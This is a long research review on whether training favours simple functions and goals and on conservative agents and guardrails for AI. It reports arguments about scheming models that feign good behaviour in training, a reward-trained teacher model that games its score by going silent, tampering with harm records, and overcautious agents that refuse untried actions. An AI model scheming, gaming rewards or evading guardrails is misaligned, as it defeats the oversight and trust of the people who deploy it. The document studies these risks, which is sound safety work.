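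A proof could avoid this difficulty by converting every direct program into a program with simulators that is at most slightly longer, much as Mindermann and Armstrong did with degenerate planner-reward pairs. Christiano's argument doesn't provide such a conversion, and anyone constructing one would have to explain how the simulators find our universe in as few bits as the direct program uses to describe it.

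A refutation would have to show that B is small compared with G at every decision that matters. The regret bound isn't enough to show this, because it limits only the total loss. One approach would be to make nostalgebraist's objection precise and prove that beings in a computable universe can't learn enough about the prior to target the people who use it. The proof would also have to cover approximations, since people could run only those.

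## Do neural networks share this preference for simplicity?

Small neural networks favour simple functions, but studies define "simple" in several ways. Researchers have measured how well a function compresses, how small the weights of a network that computes it can be, how many settings of the weights produce it, and how easily a network learns it. These measures often agree with program length, but not always.

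### Random networks

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training usually starts from random weights, so we can estimate the network's prior by drawing weights at random many times and counting how often each function results. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this for Boolean functions, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1.

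Their functions had seven input bits. Listing the outputs for all 128 possible inputs in a fixed order turns each function into a 128-bit string, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units and could express all of them. If it had no preference among functions, 100 million samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. But some functions came up far more often than others, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

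Mingard and colleagues used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression as a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It counts the distinct phrases a compressor needs to rebuild the string. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had also used other measures in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), such as the number of operations in a minimised Boolean expression. According to Mingard and colleagues, the choice of measure makes little difference to the result.

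How fast the probability falls matters because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. A prior that halves with each bit cancels this growth and spreads the total probability about evenly over all levels of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly even spread when the random weights had a standard deviation of 1. If the bias were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at each level of complexity would together be 1,024 times as probable as those 100 bits simpler.

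Raising the standard deviation to 8 weakened the bias. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones so heavily that the network nearly always produced a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test half. The strongly biased network made far fewer test errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones. The strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased one a more complex function. A strong bias therefore helps overall, but when a strongly biased network errs, it has typically fit every training example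 with a function simpler than the one the designer intended.

Training seems to preserve most of the prior. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the sampled probabilities by the chance that functions of each complexity would fit the training data. The product predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They also found that more widely spread random weights led to worse results on two standard image datasets, but in those experiments they had to measure complexity differently and couldn't calculate the chance of fitting the training data. They expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from other biases, which arise during training.

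If Lempel-Ziv compresses a long string well, the string has a short program. The reverse can fail, since the digits of π have a short program but compress poorly. With only 128 bits, even the first relationship means little, because every function in the experiment has a program of not much more than 128 bits, and changing the universal machine could reorder them all by program length.

### Short programs that networks find hard

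The parity function, which returns 1 if the number of 1s in its input is odd, is very simple by one measure and as complex as possible by another. A one-line program can compute it, but writing it for seven bits as a list of cases joined by "or" takes 64 terms, the most that any function of seven bits needs.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity to compare transformers, the networks behind language models, with multilayer perceptrons, an older and plainer design. In each task, only a hidden half of the input bits counted towards the parity. With 20 input bits there are 184,756 possible halves, so a program needs about 17.5 bits to specify the right one. With 30 input bits it needs about 27, an increase of only about ten bits, but the rule is much harder to learn. Methods that learn from statistical averages of the data, as gradient training largely does, need a number of queries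 that grows exponentially with the length of the hardest parities.

Paren measures difficulty by the number of input bits. This ranks parities in the same order as program length does, but on a completely different scale. Training can store thousands of random labels in a network, even though each label lengthens any program that reproduces them. Yet it has difficulty with parity, whose program barely grows as input bits are added.

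The transformers coped better than the perceptrons with noisy labels but had more trouble with long parities, even when these predicted the label well. The perceptrons also improved steadily with more data, but the transformers didn't always. In one comparison, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples did better than one twice as wide trained for 20,000 steps on 240,000 examples. The larger dataset slowed learning so much that accuracy stayed low even on the training examples. Allowing more steps reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

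The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the designs. But it does show that there is no single "simplicity bias of neural networks". Paren lists half a dozen definitions of "simple" from earlier work, including having few bends in the boundary between classes and being learnable by smaller networks. Paren finds no consensus, but expects the definitions to agree closely except on specially constructed functions.

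### Small weights and short programs

Many training methods include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network, small weights and short programs are closely related. These networks apply the same layers over and over and have unlimited memory, so they can run any program. Their weights are multiples of a fixed step. Let N(f) be the smallest total size of the weights, counted in steps, in any such network that computes f. As K(f) grows, the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 in

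N(f) ≈ K(f) ÷ log K(f)

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can describe a network by listing the positions and values of its nonzero weights. Each position takes about log N bits, so the program is about N log N bits long. Conversely, the choice of which weights are nonzero can store about log N bits per weight, so a network can hold any program in this pattern, read it and run it. By the formula, a function with a complexity of a million bits needs a total weight of about 50,000 steps.

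This is the closest link between networks and program length so far, but it is too imprecise to show which of two similar rules a network would favour. If one rule takes a million bits and the other takes 300 more, the formula gives a difference of about 14 steps in 50,000. The theorem only shows that a ratio approaches 1, which allows errors much larger than that.

The theorem also describes the smallest possible weights rather than the weights that training finds. Musat examined whether random small weights would reproduce the universal prior, and the partial results suggest they would not. In very wide networks with independently drawn weights, either hardly any networks have small total weight or almost no networks ever print anything.

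Ordinary networks have a fixed number of layers and can't run every program. For one common type, Arthur Jacot has linked the size of a network's weights to the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Ebtekar and colleagues note that nobody knows whether practical training minimises the quantity in Jacot's result. Circuit size also differs from program length. A program that repeats one instruction a million times is short, but a circuit without loops may need separate gates for every repetition. A bias towards small circuits would therefore resemble the speed prior more than the universal prior.

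### Volume in weight space

Another explanation of why networks generalise is the volume hypothesis: among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up most of the space, so training is likely to land on one of them. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examined why earlier tests disagreed. In one test, researchers drew random weights until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Another test, with much more data, supported the hypothesis.

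Pakman and colleagues studied networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on two sets of small images. Even the smallest network has about 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, too many to check, so they used a method from physics to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The method moves randomly through the settings, favoring accuracies it has visited less often. The advantage of ordinary training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300 to 600. This suggests that the training method matters less, and the network's design more, as examples accumulate.

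Volume can be expressed in bits. If one in a million weight settings computes a function, the function's volume corresponds to a code of about 20 bits. This is a description length in a language where the weights are the program and the network's design is the interpreter. It need not match program length on an ordinary universal machine. Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a rival explanation. Saying that good solutions take up most of the space doesn't explain why they do.

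Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies how this volume behaves near the best setting. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient λ, defined so that the volume of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a well-behaved model, λ is half the number of parameters. It is smaller when many settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. For example, if predictions depend only on the product of two parameters and the true product is zero, λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

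Troiani and Murfet connect λ with the universal prior through the sampling machine described earlier. For n independent observations x from a suitable source, and leaving out a smaller term,

−log M(x) ≤ loss of the best setting + λ log n + a constant

With a million observations, each unit of λ therefore adds about 20 bits to the bound. A low λ guarantees that M can encode the data briefly, but a high λ doesn't show that the data need a long code, because some unrelated program may encode them more briefly. The constant includes the description of the whole model. The bound concerns the probability of the data, not the program length of the function a network learns.

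### What the word "simplicity" explains

Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one such language, a code that gives each string x a length of log(1/probability of x), rounded up. The same point applies to neural networks, so a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior explains little by itself. The results of Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem because the compression method they used was designed without reference to the network. But these results show that the network's own code resembles that compressor on short strings, which is a narrower claim than that the network prefers short programs.

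Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, add that the newer explanations lack a proof like the one in classical learning theory. That proof concerns the set of functions a method can choose from. If the set is limited enough in the data it can fit, then with enough independent examples, a function's error rate in training is probably close to its error rate on new data. The individual functions can be arbitrarily complicated. Conversely, curves of the form sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, but the set of them is too flexible for the proof to apply.

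In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. A method that can fit random labels isn't choosing from a limited set of functions, as the classical theorem requires, so the theorem can't explain why the same networks do well with real labels. The usual explanation is that training picks the simplest function that fits the data. But the classical theorem is about sets of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting a single function's simplicity with its accuracy on new data. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

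Musat's paper shows that, with high probability, every looped network that fits n independent examples perfectly has an error rate below about (N log N)/n, where N is again the total weight in steps and smaller terms are left out. With a total weight of 50,000 and ten million examples, the bound is about 8%. This result may look like a counterexample, but a similar bound holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, including one that gives short names to bizarre functions. Such a bound is useful only if a function with a short code happens to fit, which depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about earlier bounds of the same type.

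They consider several ways to fill the gap, including that the world might be simple, or that people might collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The second suggestion is plausible but doesn't reassure someone trying to specify values. If a care home's forms have a box for complaints and none for neglect, the simple pattern in the records is about complaints, which are only a proxy for neglect.

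### Does training favour simple goals?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared three kinds of model that would behave equally well in training. The first has the goal its designers intended. The second works out what the designers want and aims at that. The third has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well because this helps it get through training and pursue that goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give a model this reason to behave well, so the third kind's goal can be very simple. Hubinger argued that if training favours simple models, it may well favour the third kind.

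In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that ordinary training would produce such "schemers" among advanced models with goals and an understanding of their situation, but doubted that simplicity contributed much. By the pointer argument, a simpler goal may save very little in a model that already has the concepts. Fifty bits, for example, fit into four 16-bit weights, and large models have billions of weights. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well. If a simple goal saved 50 bits but the instructions for this reasoning took 80, the program with the intended goal would be 30 bits shorter.

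Carlsmith gave more weight to a counting argument. Many goals would lead a model to scheme and relatively few would make it do what its designers intended, so it is hard to be confident that training will find one of the few. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise, since almost all functions that fit the training data fail on new data. In the experiment with Boolean functions, for example, nearly all of the 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit were useless, yet the strongly biased network found good ones for simple targets. Belrose and Pope also objected to treating a goal as a separate part that training fills in. If a goal is only a pattern in a network's behaviour, a goal that is short to state need not make the network simpler.

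Their reply defeats any argument that gives every function equal weight. Hubinger answered that we should instead count programs and give shorter ones more weight. This way of counting correctly predicts that learners generalise, but it might still favour schemers.

The argument from simplicity infers "training favours networks with this goal" from "this goal has a short description", and this step is disputed. The length of a description in words or concepts can differ from the measure of simplicity that training follows, as it does for parity. "Make the number in this register as large as possible" is a short description, but a language model trained on human conversation might need larger changes to its weights to pursue that goal than to do what a user asks. Nobody has shown which measure applies to goals in large models, so the argument doesn't yet support a prediction in either direction.

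In 2025 Adam Scherlis and Belrose made the question easier to test by developing a way to estimate how much of weight space behaves like a given trained network. Networks that fit their training data but failed on new data took up smaller regions. Researchers could use the same method to compare two models that behave alike in training, one of them deliberately given a hidden goal. The estimates are rough and cover only the region around one network, not every network with the same goal.

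Also in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied language models that had become harmful in general after further training on harmful advice in one area, such as medicine. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics. For a given size of weight change, the general version also fit the training data better. By this measure, a broad disposition was simpler than the same disposition with a restriction attached. The measure is the size of the change to an already trained model, so it is closer to conditional complexity than to the length of a program written from scratch. The result gives some support to the worry about simple goals, although the harmful behaviour wasn't hidden and the training data rewarded it directly.

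## Can a learner act safely while the right hypothesis has little weight?

A learner can sometimes act safely before it knows which hypothesis is right, by keeping several, acting where they agree and asking a person where they don't. In the care home, the complaint rule and the intended target agree about most days. A machine that kept both could judge those days without help and ask about the sedated resident, even if it considered the complaint rule far more probable. But it would have to include hypotheses with very little weight, and the more of them it includes, the more often they disagree and it has to ask.

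### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a reward-seeking agent of this kind. AIXI averages over all the worlds on its list, but the pessimistic agent considers only the most heavily weighted ones, adding them in order of weight until their combined weight passes a fraction β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose lowest reward across these worlds is highest.

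Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent draws a world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

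If the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's policy, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of its asking the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the number of requests before then.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Its proof uses the same kind of hell that trapped AIXI under the dogmatic prior. For any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise, the list contains a world that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. If β is high enough to include this world, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

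The designers don't have to say which events are bad. But the argument applies equally to good events, so an agent this cautious also wouldn't produce the first cure for a disease without its mentor.

The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (w × c)

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the weight of its hellish copy as a fraction of w. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and c is 2⁻¹⁰, keeping this chance below 1% means leaving out no more than about one part in 100 billion of the total weight.

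### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator instead of seeking reward. Its hypotheses are about what the demonstrator would do. A hypothesis belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

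Suppose a machine imitates a night nurse, and a resident starts shouting. The nurse either gives a sedative or sits with the resident. The machine has three hypotheses:

- Quiet: the nurse does whatever stops the noise, and gives the sedative 90% of the time. This has 90% of the weight.
- Rulebook: the nurse follows the written rules, and gives it 60% of the time. This has 9% of the weight.
- Care: the nurse does what is best for the resident, and gives it 10% of the time. This has 1% of the weight, and it is true.

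The rulebook hypothesis is in the set if α is at most 9/99, or about 0.09, and the care hypothesis is in it if α is at most 0.01.

| Threshold α | Leading set | Machine gives the sedative | Machine sits with the resident | Machine asks the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Quiet | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | Quiet, rulebook | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.005 | All three | 10% | 10% | 80% |

With the lowest threshold, the machine itself gives the sedative no more often than the nurse would. This holds whenever the true hypothesis is in the set, because the machine uses the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to the action. The machine itself therefore has zero probability of taking an action that the nurse would never take.

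The machine learns only when it asks. Suppose it uses the threshold of 0.005 and the nurse sits with the resident every time. After five answers, the quiet hypothesis drops out of the set and the probability of asking falls to 50%. After ten, only the care hypothesis is left and the machine stops asking. With a threshold of one in a million, it would keep asking until the twentieth answer.

### The price of a lower threshold

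The true hypothesis starts with some prior weight w, and bad luck in the early data can reduce its weight further. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where α is the threshold. In the nurse example w is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.005 guarantees only a 50% chance of this. A 95% guarantee needs a threshold of 0.0005.

They also limit the requests. If A is the number of possible actions,

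expected total of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

A thousand steps, each with a 10% chance of asking, add 1 to this total. Since the total is finite, asking must become rare, though it need not stop.

The complexity gap also affects this limit, because each extra bit in the true hypothesis halves w. Keeping the same guarantee then requires halving α, which makes the limit on requests about 16 times larger. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the limit is above 2¹²⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice. Whether a real learner faces a limit this high depends on how large the gap is once it knows the world.

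The limit is a worst case, and the imitator may make far fewer requests. In one simulation, it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 hypotheses about the demonstrator and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged about 487 requests per run, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit would be about 10⁵⁰ requests. The answers quickly separated the hypotheses, which made the task easy in one respect.

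Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first. This quickly raises the weight of the true hypothesis if many false hypotheses make different predictions. It doesn't help against a false hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one throughout this period. The complaint rule, for example, agrees with the true hypothesis until a resident is too sedated to complain. But if the threshold is low enough, the imitator will ask about that resident instead of guessing.

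The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, and the designers must estimate its weight to choose α. The imitator also copies the nurse's mistakes. Separating those mistakes from the nurse's aims would still take normative assumptions.

### Staying close to a predictor of people

A common way to train language models is to reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from a base model that only predicts human text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is how much evidence an observer watching the actions would expect to gain that the trained model, rather than the base model, was choosing them.

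Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why keeping an agent close to a base model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the base model gives it a probability of one in a million because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it gives some probability to an action they never take.

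Their main theorem concerns a base model that uses Solomonoff induction to predict people. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is another that predicts the same actions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts actions that pursue the agent's reward. This resembles the rule that alternates for eight symbols and then prints only 1s. The second hypothesis is longer mainly because it also has to describe the event, the reward and a number used in searching for a high-reward plan.

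Suppose this takes 100 bits. However much training data there is before the event, it can't count against the longer hypotheses, so they keep at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight. Once the event happens, the agent can pursue near-maximal reward using about 100 bits in total, or 0.0001 bits per action over a million actions.

As training data grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

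In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the base model. The teacher could diverge from the base model by at most 10 nats per conversation in one setting and 20 in another (about 14 and 29 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the scoring program rated as neutral, at half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came in the teacher's first few replies. After that, staying silent added little because the base model assigned high probability to more silence.

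With the smaller budget, the teacher became quieter but couldn't stay completely silent. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over those of the teacher with the larger budget 89% of the time.

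The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can switch, with little penalty, to simple behaviour that people would rarely show, in this case silence. It doesn't test the claim that plans with near-maximal reward are themselves simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's distance from the cautious imitator instead. If the true hypothesis is in the leading set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. The agent must sometimes decline to act, and the limit may stop it from finding good plans that no person would think of. They had no practical version to test.

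### Limits on the probability of harm

The same set can also be used to check another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the set to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates of harm may hide that member's warning, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as that member's.

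Suppose the estimated chance that a sedative would harm the resident is 0.1% under the quiet hypothesis, 2% under the rulebook hypothesis and 40% under the care hypothesis. The weighted average is 0.67%, so a guardrail that blocks actions when the average is above 1% would allow the sedative. A guardrail that applies the same limit to the highest estimate in the full set would block it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is never below the true theory's estimate.

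Records of harm raise the same problem as the reward terminal, because one theory may predict when harm occurs and another may predict when somebody records it. A low enough threshold keeps both theories in the set. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails on a simulated agent with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a threshold made the machine explode, killing the agent. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. The agent often died when α was near 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, so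 the theorem's guarantee gave no clear advantage in this test.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, in 2025. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build such a system. The article described the system as still under construction.

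The programme's most detailed result so far is a safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the Bayesian probability of statements. Its training data distinguish "a doctor wrote that the drug works" from "the drug works", so that it can explain what people say without adopting their claims or aims. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much.

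Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The paper argues, without measuring either quantity, that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions proposed experiments to test them.

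Bengio and colleagues specify what the training method must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They expect "the drug works" to acquire its ordinary meaning partly because one fact can explain many people's statements more briefly than a separate account of each person. This simplicity argument for the truth is weaker where people share a mistake, because one account of the mistake can also explain all their statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

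The argument also shows safety only relative to the posterior. If the correct theory of harm has 1% of the weight, an honest predictor will report the weighted average, which was 0.67% for the sedative. The paper leaves open whether the data are enough for the posterior to reflect the dangers that matter.

### Cost, caution and the missing posterior

Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Donors, governments or AI companies would therefore have to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model, and asks why anyone would use the untrusted model if the guard were equally capable. One answer is that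 people want agents to carry out tasks, which a predictor doesn't do by itself. But they would then have to pay for two advanced systems and the people who answer requests for help.

The complexity gap also makes excessive caution more likely. Suppose the intended target is 300 bits longer than the complaint rule, so the threshold must be below 2⁻³⁰⁰. The set then includes the complaint rule combined with almost any prohibition that takes fewer than 300 bits to state, such as "opening a window is a disaster", unless the data contradict it. For almost any untried action, some hypothesis in the set then predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, since each demonstration removes some of these prohibitions, but they list the problem as open.

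All these guarantees use exact posterior weights, which no program can compute for the universal prior. Approximating the leading set is harder than approximating the average prediction, because the set depends on theories that contribute almost nothing to the average. If theories are drawn at random by weight, finding one with 1% of the weight would take about 100 draws, but finding one 300 bits behind the leader would take about 2³⁰⁰. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

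A practical substitute is to train several neural networks on the same data and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Networks with the same bias towards simple functions might all learn the complaint rule and would then agree that the sedated resident had a good day.
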